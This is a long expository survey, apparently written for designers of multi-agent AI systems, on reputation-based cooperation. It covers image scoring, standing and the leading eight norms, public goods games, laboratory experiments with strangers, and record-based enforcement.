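The objection is this strong because g equals l in the donation game, so refusing to help saves the same amount whatever the partner does. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) show that a population can still cooperate in this case through strategies that leave agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting. However, none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, because none can outperform every small group that deviates from it. In games where l is larger than g, an agent saves more by defecting on a defector than on a cooperator. Clark and colleagues use this difference to give agents a positive reason to discriminate.

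### How one refusal leads to others

Even if agents were willing to punish defectors, doing so would lower their own scores under image scoring. Suppose four players, Amara, Boris, Chen and Dina, can see each other's scores. Amara always defects and has a bad score. The other three are discriminators with good scores.

1. Boris is the donor and Amara the recipient. He refuses her, as he should, and his score turns bad.
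2. Chen is the donor and Boris the recipient. Chen sees only that Boris refused somebody, so he refuses Boris. Boris loses 3, having saved 1 by refusing Amara. Chen's score turns bad.
3. Dina is the donor and Chen the recipient. She refuses him for the same reason, and her score turns bad too.

All three now have the same score as Amara, although none of them has refused anyone with a good score. Each refusal also wasted a gain of 2, for a total of 6.

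Boris can repair his score by helping a good recipient the next time he is a donor. But on average he will be a recipient once before then, so each bad score leads to about one more before it can be repaired. The original score, which adds up points over a lifetime, gives some protection. If Boris had started with one point, refusing Amara would have left him at 0, and a player with k = 0 would still help him.

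A few defectors can therefore ruin the scores of many other agents. In the companion paper's version where everyone both gives and receives in each round, a discriminator has a good score only if its last recipient had one. If 1% of agents defect and 99% discriminate, the share with good scores shrinks by 1% every round, and after fifty rounds about 40% of the population has a bad score. Even if agents leave at random after an average of fifty further rounds and newcomers start with good scores, the share with bad scores settles at one third. In a population of a million, 10,000 defectors would leave about 333,000 agents with bad scores, nearly all of them discriminators.

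Unconditional helpers can stop this spread because they keep their good scores no matter whom they meet. If 9% of agents help everyone and 1% defect, the share of good scores settles at 90% in the version without turnover. But these helpers also give to defectors.

Mistakes do similar damage. An honest agent whose help fails to arrive gets a bad score, so discriminators always have somebody to refuse, even in a population without defectors. Discriminators lose points by refusing and so earn less than unconditional helpers, who no longer need luck to spread. Once there are enough unconditional helpers, defectors can invade. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, concluded that indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring when players make errors.

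### Why image scoring won, and when it lost

If refusing a defector is against a player's interest, the success of discriminators in the 1998 simulations is puzzling. Leimar and Hammerstein pointed out that those simulations followed a single small group with no migration, where drift is strong. They ran new simulations with many groups linked by migration to examine the role of drift. Selection eliminated image scoring unless drift was very strong or helping took very little from the donor. They also tested standing, under which refusing a bad recipient does not harm the donor's reputation, and found that it usually beat image scoring.

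The 1998 simulations had both of the conditions that favour image scoring, since there were at most 100 players and a helper gave up only a tenth of what the recipient gained. The running example has neither condition, because drift is very weak among a million agents and a helper gives up a third of what the recipient gains.

A developer could program its agents to discriminate whether or not they benefited from it. But a developer that cares how well its own agents do has the same incentive not to, because its agents would earn more by helping everyone and leaving other developers' agents to refuse help.

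Nowak and Sigmund defended image scoring on the grounds that it requires less information than standing. They knew of standing from the economist Robert Sugden, who had proposed a version in 1986, and they thought it a good approximation to how people behave. But they worried that observers with incomplete information would mistake justified refusals for cheating, and that such mistakes could spread. An observer who uses image scoring only needs to know whether the donor helped. Nowak and Sigmund called this rule "less demanding" and said it still works.

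Image scoring is less demanding, but Leimar and Hammerstein dispute whether it still works, and their objection holds even if every player knows every score perfectly. Later authors found special conditions under which image scoring can succeed. For example, *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012) reports that it can stabilise cooperation if players have three possible reputations instead of two.

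Reducing the information needed also matters less for software than for people who rely on memory and gossip, because a log can easily store the recipient's current score beside each refusal.

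## Standing and the leading eight, 1986 to 2026

If a log stores the recipient's score beside each refusal, agents can excuse the refusals that punish cheats. Sugden proposed a rule of this kind in 1986, in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. A player in good standing is entitled to help, and loses that standing by refusing to help someone who also has it. A player can refuse someone in bad standing without losing good standing. A player in bad standing can regain good standing by helping again.

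*Reciprocity* (Sugden, 2005), a chapter in the later edition of the book, opens with an American and an English academic who have exchanged houses. Each wants to throw a farewell party and leave the other with cigarette burns and beer stains. Neither has much to fear from the other once they have gone home. But suppose an academic in Paris hears about the Englishman's party and refuses to exchange houses with him. Under Sugden's rule she keeps her good standing, while under image scoring her refusal would count against her.

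Biologists returned to standing when they found problems with image scoring. Leimar and Hammerstein's simulations favoured standing, and two years later Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that it is evolutionarily stable even when players make errors.

### The four players again

Amara, who always defects, again starts with a bad reputation, and the discriminators Boris, Chen and Dina start with good ones.

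1. Boris is the donor and Amara the recipient. He refuses her. Her reputation is bad, so his stays good.
2. Chen is the donor and Boris the recipient. Chen sees a good reputation and helps. Boris gains 3.
3. Dina is the donor and Chen the recipient. She helps him for the same reason, and he gains 3.

Only Amara goes without help, so the players miss a gain of 2. Under image scoring, they missed a gain of 6 in the same three meetings, and all four ended with bad scores.

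Standing also gives Boris a selfish reason to refuse Amara. His reputation will be good whether he helps her or not, and refusing leaves him better off by 1. He still has a reason to help Chen or Dina, because refusing either would give him a bad reputation.

### Searching through every rule

Sugden's rule is only one way to define a good reputation. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested every definition of a certain size to see which could sustain cooperation.

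Every player in their model has a public reputation, which is either good or bad. An assessment rule updates the donor's reputation based on whether the donor helped, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. Each of these three facts has two possible values, which gives eight situations. A rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation in each situation, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible assessment rules.

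A player also needs an action rule, which determines whether it helps, given its own reputation and the recipient's. Each reputation is either good or bad, so there are four situations and 2^4 = 16 action rules. Pairing these with the 256 rules for assigning reputations gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested each combination by supposing that a whole population used it and asking whether a few players with a different action rule could do better. In their model, players sometimes failed to give help they intended to give, and observers sometimes reported a deal wrongly. A combination also had to keep cooperation high, because universal defection is stable too. Only eight combinations passed, and they became known as the leading eight. None of them relies on first-order information alone.

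The eight have most of their assessments in common:

| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | New reputation if the donor helps | New reputation if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | *Varies* | Good |
| Bad | Bad | *Varies* | *Varies* |

Five of the eight entries are the same in every rule. The other three can be good or bad in any combination, which gives 2^3 = 8 rules (*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, 2023).

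In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) worked out what each of the shared entries does. Good players who help each other stay good, which keeps cooperation going. Anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad, which identifies defectors. A good player can punish a bad one by refusing to help, without losing its good reputation. A bad player who helps a good one becomes good again, which Ohtsuki and Iwasa describe as apology and forgiveness.

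The leading eight's action rules differ only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. Under all eight, every donor helps good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. Under two of the rules, a bad donor helps a bad recipient because helping would restore the donor's reputation and refusing would not. Under the other six, it refuses.

### Simple standing and stern judging

Two of the leading eight, simple standing and stern judging, ignore the donor's own reputation, so they need only second-order information. Under all eight rules, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, so under these two a bad donor who does the same must become good. The two rules differ only in how they judge a donor who helps a bad recipient, who gets a good reputation under simple standing and a bad one under stern judging.

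The choice matters to an agent deciding whether to help a known cheat. If it expects fifty more deals, a good reputation is again worth about 2.88 to it, and helping lowers its payoff by 1.

| | Reputation after helping the cheat | Reputation after refusing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | −1.88 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 1 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 3.88 |

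Under simple standing, an agent that helps everybody therefore does worse than its neighbours, but only by 1 for each bad recipient it meets. Such agents can persist, and defectors exploit them. Under stern judging, the loss from helping everybody is nearly four times as large in this example. Helping is also risky for an agent that can't look up the recipient, whereas under simple standing it is always safe.

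Simple standing is the most lenient of the leading eight, since it fills all three varying entries with "good". By this measure, the strictest is judging, a third-order rule that fills all three with "bad". Stern judging is less strict than judging because it lets a bad donor regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad player. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), which uses simple standing and stern judging as test opponents, nevertheless places them at the lenient and strict ends of the leading eight.

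Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested each assessment rule in a population where everyone already used it, so their search can't show which rule would win if people disagreed about what is good. Uchida and Sigmund compared stern judging directly with standing and found that players who used stern judging were more likely to earn the higher payoff, according to *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013).

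### Recovering from a mistake

Suppose Boris tries to help Chen and the transfer fails. Everyone believes he refused to help a player with a good reputation, so his own turns bad.

1. Dina is the donor and Boris the recipient. She refuses him and keeps her good reputation. Boris misses out on 3.
2. Boris is the donor and Chen the recipient. Boris helps, and his reputation is good again.
3. Chen is the donor and Boris the recipient. Chen helps him as though nothing had happened.

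Boris can expect about one such refusal before his next turn as a donor, so his mistake wastes about 4 in total, 2 from the failed transfer and 2 from the refusal. Nobody else's reputation suffers, whereas under image scoring Dina would now have a bad score as well.

The damage stays small when mistakes are routine. Let e be the chance that intended help fails and h the share of agents with good reputations. Under simple standing or stern judging, a donor that follows the rule ends up with a bad reputation only if its recipient was good and its help failed, which has a chance of eh. The share of good reputations therefore settles where h = 1 − eh, or

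h = 1/(1 + e).

If one attempt in a thousand fails, about 1,000 of a million agents have a bad reputation at any time, and agents receive help in 99.8% of deals. Plain contagion would destroy cooperation at that error rate. Even if one attempt in twenty fails, 95% of agents have good reputations and agents receive help in about 90% of deals. An agent that cheats deliberately still loses nearly all the future help that a good reputation would have brought.

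The three varying entries can matter a lot after a much larger accident, such as a fault that marks every agent as bad. Under simple standing or stern judging, agents recover almost immediately because each donor earns a good reputation by refusing its bad recipient.

Under judging, a bad donor can recover only by helping a good recipient, and good recipients may be very rare. Suppose that one agent in a million still has a good reputation and that every agent acts as a donor once per round. Without further errors, an agent is still bad after a round only if both it and its recipient were bad before. The share of bad reputations is therefore squared every round. The share of uninfected agents shrinks in the same way under contagion, so good reputations spread as quickly as defection did there, in a little over twenty rounds. If no good agent is left, recovery cannot begin until an agent receives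 a good reputation by mistake.

### What somebody has to know

A donor needs to know the recipient's current reputation and, under two of the eight rules, its own. Whoever updates the reputations needs to know more:

- whether the donor helped;
- what reputation the recipient had at the time;
- for every rule except simple standing and stern judging, what reputation the donor had.

Storing a good-or-bad label for each of a million agents takes only 125 kilobytes. Keeping the labels correct is harder, because each one sums up a long history. Whether Boris was right to refuse Amara depends on her reputation, which depends on what she last did and to whom, and so on backwards. An agent with only a raw log of actions would have to trace this chain itself.

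Under simple standing the chain is usually short, because help always earns a good reputation and the agent can stop at the first act of help it finds. Under stern judging the agent has to continue, because the help may have gone to a cheat. It can stop only at a recipient that had never been a donor and so still had a newcomer's good reputation. If agents expect fifty more deals, the chain is about 26 log entries long on average. One wrong entry in the chain would reverse the verdict.

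A shared label spares agents this work and limits the damage from a wrong entry. If the registry wrongly lists Chen as bad, a donor that consults it will refuse him, but observers who consult the same registry will approve, so the donor's reputation won't suffer. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results depend on this agreement, since everyone in their model holds the same opinion of each player even when the opinion is wrong.

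### Does more information help?

Second-order information works much better than first-order information, and Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether a richer rule works better still. They added a fourth fact, the recipient's previous reputation. An assessment rule then has to cover 16 situations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible assessment rules, and players can choose among 256 action rules.

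They measured the complexity of a rule by writing down the shortest logical formula for when a donor is good and counting the conditions in it:

| Rule | A donor is good if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | it helped | 1 |
| Simple standing | it helped, or the recipient was bad | 2 |
| Stern judging | it helped and the recipient was good, or it refused and the recipient was bad | 4 |
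| Judging | as in stern judging, except that a donor who refuses a bad recipient must already have been good | 5 |

The most complex rule has a score of 32.

Santos and colleagues then simulated populations of 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1. Each population had one fixed assessment rule, while the players' action rules evolved. Players started with random action rules, tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switched to a random action rule. Three kinds of error each occurred 1% of the time: players failed to help when they intended to, observers assigned the wrong reputation, and individuals misread somebody's reputation.

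Stern judging produced help in more than 90% of interactions, and more complex rules did not do noticeably better. About 2% of the 256 third-order rules exceeded 90% cooperation, but only about 0.2% of the 65,536 fourth-order rules did. Simple standing had worked well when players could use at most third-order information, but it no longer sustained much cooperation once they could also base their help on the recipient's past.

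This failure of simple standing is surprising because observers still judged players exactly as before, and the only change was that players had more action rules to choose from. One likely reason is that simple standing barely penalises players for helping bad recipients. Many of the new action rules involve helping some bad recipients, and players who adopt them keep their good reputations. If enough players do so, defectors can exploit them, much as they exploit unconditional helpers under image scoring. Santos and colleagues don't test this explanation separately, but the pattern they found among the successful rules fits it.

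In that pattern, a donor's treatment of "enduring" players, whose current and previous reputations are the same, matters most. A donor becomes good by helping an enduringly good player and bad by refusing one. A good donor stays good by refusing an enduringly bad player and becomes bad by helping one. A good donor that helps a bad recipient must therefore become bad, which settles one of the three entries that vary among the leading eight. Only four of the eight meet this requirement, including stern judging but not simple standing.

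When Santos and colleagues penalized complicated action rules, stern judging still did well, but the fourth-order rules stopped sustaining cooperation. Software would face almost no such penalty, because it can look up an answer in a table of sixteen entries as easily as in one of four. The more useful result for a designer of AI systems is that the extra information brought no benefit even without the penalty. Santos and colleagues point to a similar finding about online trading platforms, where publishing a seller's detailed feedback history produced no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating.

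They report that their results don't depend on the population size or on the ratio of b to c. But their simulations, like Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, assume that one bystander's verdict reaches everyone.

### Groups of three or more

A donor in a pair can refuse to help a cheat without hurting anyone else, but in a group that is often impossible. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a public goods game in which each member of a group can pay 1 into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by R, which is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of members, and divides the result equally among all of them.

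With three members and R = 2, each earns 1 if everyone contributes. If one keeps its money, it earns 4/3 and the two contributors earn 1/3 each. Contributors can punish the free rider in later rounds only by withholding their own contributions, which also hurts any honest member.

Wei and colleagues examined the possible rules for groups of three, with each kind of error occurring 2% of the time, and summarised the most robust ones as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both partners have good reputations, and a good player should withhold its contribution if exactly one is bad. They found that a natural extension of the leading eight, in which players stop contributing only when all their partners are bad, is too lenient.

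This is because defectors are rare when they first appear, so a defector is almost always in a group with two cooperators, each of whom sees one good partner and one bad one. If cooperators punished only when both partners were bad, defectors would hardly ever be punished and would multiply. Groups with two bad members are rare in a healthy population, so what the rule requires in them matters little.

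The principle fixes five of the twelve entries in an assessment rule for three players. The other seven are free, which gives 2^7 = 128 rules, each with one matching action rule. When R was 2, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations that sustained some cooperation. When they lowered R to 1.1, which makes contributing much less worthwhile, only these 128 remained. For pairs, the same analysis reproduces the leading eight.

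Unlike pairs, groups can also get stuck with mostly bad reputations. Of the 128 combinations, 12 have a tipping point. Cooperation recovers if the share of good reputations starts above that point, and otherwise almost everyone ends up bad. The strictest of these rules let a bad player recover only by contributing in a group where both partners are good. If a share h of players is good, the chance of having two good partners is h², compared with h for one good partner in a pair. At h = 1%, the chance in a group is one in 10,000, and errors ruin good reputations faster than bad players can repair theirs. A fault that marked most agents as bad could therefore do permanent damage under these rules.

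Wei and colleagues suggest making it easier for players with bad reputations to recover. They also found that the trap disappears if undeserved bad ratings are not much more common than undeserved good ones. Undeserved good ratings make defectors harder to identify, but they help a population escape the trap when nearly everyone has a bad reputation.

They confirmed the principle for groups of three and four. If 1% of agents have bad reputations, an agent in a group of three has a bad partner about 2% of the time, but an agent in a group of a hundred has at least one about 63% of the time. In such large groups, agents that stopped contributing whenever they had a bad partner would spend most of their time punishing each other for the conduct of a few. Large teams would probably need a way to exclude a single member.

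Wei and colleagues also asked two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in the three-player game. They labelled the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words, and repeated each question 50 times. When the prompt gave only the game and the players' reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the partners' reputations. This is close to image scoring, so agents that judged each other this way would give bad reputations to those who punished cheats. When the prompt described what the leading eight have in common, or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, the models became more willing to approve of withholding from bad partners. They approved mainly when both partners were bad, and approved of "one bad, halt" in only a minority of cases.

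## What people did in the laboratory, 2000 to 2020

Kandori and Ellison proved that contagion can sustain cooperation among strangers, but they did not show whether a group would settle on cooperation or universal defection. In the 2000s, economists began to test which outcome people reach.

A laboratory can't run a game forever, so experimenters end it at random. After each round the computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the game stops if the number is above, say, 90. The continuation probability is then 0.9, so in every round players can expect an average of nine more. A session contains several games in a row, which gives people time to learn.

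### Fixed pairs and strangers

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran games of this kind with students in groups of 14 or 6. Cooperating cost a player 10 cents and gave the partner 20. In some groups, pairs stayed together for a whole game. In others, each player met a random, anonymous partner every round.

Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion was an equilibrium for every even group size up to 30, the number of computers in their laboratory. Every player also saw the random number that decided whether the game continued, so a group could have used it to time an amnesty like Ellison's.

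In the first round, 48% of players in fixed pairs and 43% of those with random partners cooperated in the groups of 14. Cooperation in fixed pairs rose from 46% in the first half of a session to 63% in the second, while cooperation with random partners fell from 10.5% to 4.5%.

| Group size | Partners | What players knew about a partner's past | Cooperation over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Fixed | Everything since the game began | 55% |
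| 14 | Random | Nothing | 7.5% |
| 14 | Random | The average payoff in the partner's last pair | 18% |
| 14 | Random | The partner's last action | 17% |
| 6 | Fixed | Everything since the game began | 51% |
| 6 | Random | Nothing | 15% |

Showing players their partner's last action raised cooperation only slightly. This was only first-order information, so players couldn't use it to tell punishers from cheats.

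Duffy and Ochs also let two groups play in fixed pairs until they were cooperating at a high rate, then announced that partners would be random from then on. Cooperation dropped at once and soon approached zero. Two other groups switched from random to fixed partners, and their cooperation rose just as promptly. A group's habit of cooperating did not survive the loss of fixed partners, even though cooperation was still an equilibrium, so a failure to get started does not fully explain why strangers cooperated so little.

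In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each player how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before the player would too. A third of the 42 players said they would never cooperate, and the rest gave numbers that averaged 8. When the players then played the repeated game with random partners, they cooperated in only 4% of their choices.

Most of them were therefore willing to cooperate if enough others did, but too few ever did. In the main sessions with random partners, 43% of players cooperated in the first round, so a player could expect five or six of the other 13 to cooperate. That was already fewer than the average willing player wanted, and each player who stopped cooperating reduced the number further.

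### Groups of four

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation among strangers. They divided students into groups of only four and re-paired them at random every round. After each round the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so players could expect 19 more rounds. A player who cooperated gave up 5 points, and the partner gained 20. Each student played five games, each with three new people.

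There were four versions of the experiment, with 50 groups in each:

| What players knew or could do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| They saw only their own deals, without names | 59.5% |
| They also saw everyone's actions, without names | 58.6% |
| They saw only their own deals, but could pay to fine a partner | 74.2% |
| They saw everyone's full history, with identifying numbers | 81.5% |

With anonymous partners and no other information, cooperation rose with experience, from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. Camera and Casari attribute the contrast with Duffy and Ochs's results to better payoffs, longer games and smaller groups. Size seems to matter a good deal, because cooperation was only 23.6% when they ran the same anonymous game in groups of 14. (The comparison isn't quite fair, since the groups of 14 played a single game and had no chance to learn from earlier ones.)

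A group of four is also an odd place to test contagion, because retaliating against everybody in such a small group is not very different from ordinary revenge. A player who has just been cheated and retaliates against the next partner will punish the cheat one time in three, compared with one time in 13 in a group of 14.

Players used fines in a way that standard theory doesn't predict. After seeing what the partner had done, a player could pay 5 points to take 10 away from the partner. A selfish player would never do this, because nobody outside the pair could see the fine and defecting would bring any later advantage for fewer points. Yet players who had cooperated with a defector fined that partner 58% of the time.

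The fines seem to have mainly affected the victims' behavior. Victims who fined the cheat cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not. They had already punished the offender, so they had less reason to punish the next person they met, and fewer defections spread.

But each fine destroyed 15 points, as much as one player gains in a round when both partners cooperate instead of defecting. Groups with fines achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 60% for groups without fines and 82% for groups with named histories.

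### Contagion or something milder?

Camera and Casari estimated that, with anonymous partners and private histories, the average player's cooperation fell sharply after a partner defected and did not recover within five rounds. This average behavior roughly matched the contagion strategy.

Bigoni, Camera and Casari report in *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers* that, in their earlier work, only one player in four behaved consistently with the contagion strategy. The others played in various ways and kept experimenting even after several games. The paper also compares students in the four-person game with 80 clerical workers from the same university. The workers cooperated less than the students, were more likely to defect whatever happened and were less inclined to punish, so student results may overstate how readily other adults would enforce a norm.

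When players had more information, they mainly used the part about their own interactions. Players who saw everyone's actions without names reacted much less to a defection in the other pair in their group than to one by their own partner, even though the strongest threat available was to stop cooperating as soon as anyone in the group defected.

In the most revealing version, which had named histories, each player could look up how a partner had treated the other two members of the group. That information is enough for community enforcement, but Camera and Casari found that people mostly practised personal enforcement. The average player punished those who had cheated him or her, kept cooperating with the rest, and largely ignored defections against others.

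Punishment by victims was enough in a group of four. By the earlier formula for personal enforcement, a victim's grudge deters cheating in a group that size if the cheat expects at least one more round, and these players expected 19. With the same payoffs and a million agents, the cheat would have to expect 333,333. Because the punishment that Camera and Casari observed came mostly from victims, the 81.5% cooperation rate is weak evidence that a large population would do as well with the same records. Fear of a bad reputation may still have deterred some players from cheating, and Camera and Casari may well be right to conclude that institutions which track reputations, such as credit histories, matter for cooperation.

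### One person among eleven robots

Cooperation among strangers might fail because people can't work out the consequences of defecting, or because they don't trust each other to follow the contagion strategy. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, separated these explanations by replacing most of the players with robots programmed to play that strategy. Each population had 12 members, and the human players knew how many were robots and what rule the robots followed. The continuation probability was 0.75, so the expected number of further rounds was three.

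Duffy and Xie also varied how many members played together each round. In a group of six, one defection makes the five others start defecting, so defection spreads faster than in pairs. A cooperator gave the other members a total of 1, split equally, whatever the group's size.

| Humans and robots | Playing together | Cost of cooperating | Does contagion make cheating unprofitable? | Cooperation by humans |
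|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 80% |
| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.5 | No | 36% |
| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.3 | Yes | 69% |
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.6 | Yes | 80% |
| 1 and 11 | 3 | 0.6 | No | 44% |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 42% |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

People who played only with robots cooperated much more when cheating was unprofitable than when it was profitable. They had to discover how soon a defection would lead the robots to defect against them, and in the first version listed they were cooperating 87% of the time by the second half of the session. So they could work out, at least roughly, whether cheating was profitable.

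Cooperation almost disappeared when Duffy and Xie added other humans to the population, for a total of six, even though the payoffs and the equilibrium were the same as in the first version. They didn't run the game with 12 humans, because they expected cooperation to be close to zero. They attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about what the others will do.

The doubt was reasonable, because the speed that makes contagion a good deterrent also makes it easy for one person to set off. When six people play together, a single defection in the first round reaches half the population immediately and nearly everyone in the next round. If each of the other five people has a 10% chance of opening with a defection, the chance that none of them does is 59%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls to 3%.

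The humans in the last version still acted as the contagion strategy prescribes in about 80% of their choices, because the strategy prescribes defecting forever once a player has seen or committed a defection. In rounds before that had happened, they cooperated only 11% of the time in one session and 38% in the other. The share of actions that fit contagion can therefore be high even when few people cooperate.

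Bigoni and colleagues calculate that in the four-person game, contagion supports cooperation when δ is at least 0.443, if everyone is sure to follow the strategy. If a player instead thinks each of the other three is as likely to defect always as to follow the strategy, the player does at least as well by following it only if δ is at least 0.763. Camera and Casari's groups played with a δ of 0.95, so the strategy could still be worth following even if players doubted each other a lot.

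In larger groups, a player with the same doubts should defect. If each of the others has a one in two chance of following the strategy, the chance that they all do is one in eight with three others, but one in 8,192 with 13. Among a million agents, even if each had only a one in a million chance of opening with a defection, the chance that nobody did would be about 37%. As the population grows, the number of further rounds that contagion needs rises very slowly, as the earlier calculations showed, but the confidence that players need in one another rises much faster.

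### Helping people with a good name

Biologists tested the effect of reputation in games where only one player in each pair could give. In *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) let students in small groups give money to one another under rules that prevented direct repayment. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others. Students gave more often to recipients who had been generous, as Nowak and Sigmund had predicted two years earlier.

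This result is consistent with both image scoring and standing. If most people in a group have good reputations, nearly every refusal is a refusal to help a good person, and both rules count it against the donor. Milinski and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, therefore secretly told one player in each group never to give. Under standing, refusing to help this player should not have hurt a donor's reputation. The researchers concluded that people's behaviour fitted image scoring better than standing.

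If people judge each other this way, they punish those who refuse to help defectors, and theorists had already shown that this can badly undermine cooperation. One likely reason for judging this way is the demand on memory, since to excuse a refusal, a donor has to remember both what the recipient did and how the person they refused had behaved before. People may do better when a screen shows them this history.

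In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) tested how information about recipients affects giving. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some saw the recipient's last action (first-order information), and others also saw the reputation of the person that action had affected (second-order information). Some donors gave even without information, but how much they gave depended heavily on the cost of giving. First-order information increased giving when the cost was high. Second-order information increased it further, whatever the cost.

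Later work suggests that people will also ask for the context when it isn't given to them. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), donors learned what a recipient had done and could request information about the person it was done to. Many asked, and took the answer into account when deciding whether to help. This doesn't quite contradict the 2001 result, since the earlier players had to keep track of the context themselves.

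These results are more encouraging than those on contagion, but they concern a different question. As Duffy and Ochs point out, Bolton and colleagues' game had a fixed number of rounds. Selfish players would give nothing in the last round, hence nothing in the one before, and so on back to the start, so the only equilibrium was never to give. People gave anyway, whereas in Duffy and Ochs's own experiment a cooperative equilibrium existed and people didn't reach it. The giving in Bolton and colleagues' game shows that people care about fairness, or about being seen to be fair, but it doesn't show that reputation would make selfish players cooperate.

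Cooperation may not last even when players can see some of a partner's history. Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) showed players parts of that history in a modified prisoner's dilemma with random matching and no fixed end. According to Duffy and Ochs, the information players saw greatly affected cooperation at first, but cooperation declined with experience. Camera and Casari report that it fell from 25% to 11% over about seven games, in groups of 10 to 14.

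All these groups were much smaller than a population of a million, and in most of them players could expect to meet the same people again. This may explain why Camera and Casari's players ignored what their partners had done to others. With only three possible partners, they soon had their own experience to rely on. Wedekind and Milinski's donors had no such experience and used the recipient's record. In a very large population, nearly every partner is someone an agent has never dealt with, so the agent's situation is closer to that of the donors.

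## Records and turnover, 1992 to 2026

An agent that has never dealt with its partner can judge the partner only by a record. Kandori showed in 1992 that a patient community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent has one regularly updated label. Each update depends only on the two partners' labels and actions.

Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite (1995), in *Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, proved a similar theorem using a label they called a status. The strategies in their proof punish a deviation forever, so, as Clark and colleagues point out, they aren't robust to errors.

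Standing is a label of this kind. Whoever revises Boris's label after he refuses Amara must know what her label was at the time. Economists have since asked how much of this a record can leave out. It helps to have separate names for three kinds of record:

- An **action record** depends only on what its owner did.
- An **outcome record** depends on what both partners did in each of its owner's deals. (Clark and colleagues call this second-order, which is not the biologists' meaning.)
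- A **label** can also depend on the partner's label.

### Judging a partner by past actions alone

*Community Enforcement when Players Observe Partners' Past Play* (Satoru Takahashi, 2010) showed that action records can support full cooperation. Players in the model see all of a partner's past actions, but not the actions of that partner's past opponents.

One way to achieve this is to make every agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the running example, agents expect fifty more deals. Suppose they always help a partner who helped last time, and help a partner who refused last time with a chance of 66%. An agent that refuses now saves 1, but its chance of receiving help in the next round falls by 34 percentage points. That lowers its expected payoff by 1.02 if it is still there, or by exactly 1 after allowing for the chance that it leaves. The agent does equally well either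 way, so it is willing to follow the rule, including when the rule requires it to refuse a cheat.

A small change in payoffs breaks the tie. Suppose that helping lowers one agent's payoff by 1.01 and another's by 0.99. The first would refuse everybody and the second would help everybody, whatever their partners' records. But if agents ignore records, a good record brings no benefit and nobody has a reason to help. Economists call an equilibrium purifiable if it survives small private differences in payoffs like these. Pei insists on this property because a model's payoffs are only approximately right.

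For games where l is larger than g, Takahashi also found equilibria in which agents strictly prefer to follow the rule. However, his model has no errors or newcomers, and Clark and colleagues note that its players use a shared calendar to coordinate.

In *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (2019), V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas studied records that expire. Suppose lenders meet random borrowers, and a default stays on a borrower's record for ten rounds. Lenders are meant to refuse anyone with a default on record. But a borrower whose default is about to expire has nearly as much to lose from a new one as a borrower with a clean record, so a lender can profitably trust it. Exclusion then lasts only nine rounds, which makes borrowers in the ninth round worth trusting too, and the same reasoning repeats until no punishment is left.

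Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to give lenders less information. If a lender sees only whether a borrower defaulted in the last ten rounds, it can't tell one near the end of its exclusion from one that has just defaulted. Recent defaulters have little to lose by defaulting again, so the lender refuses every borrower with a default in that period. Publishing full dated histories in this setting would let lenders tell these borrowers apart, and the punishment would break down.

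Only borrowers can cheat in this market, so cooperation is easier to enforce than in the prisoner's dilemma. Lenders have no record to damage, so refusing a bad borrower does not set off further punishment. Fudenberg and Wolitzky note that community enforcement can then be as efficient as a lasting partnership between two players.

### Newcomers with blank records

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, built errors and turnover into their model. They treat their large population as a continuum, so two players never meet twice and contagion cannot work. Newcomers with blank records replace the players who leave after each round, and there is no common starting date. Clark and colleagues look for steady states, in which players come and go but the share with each record stays the same.

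In the simplest version, a record is a count of its owner's defections. Whenever a player cooperates, the count still goes up with probability e, because of a slip or a recording error. Partners see only each other's counts.

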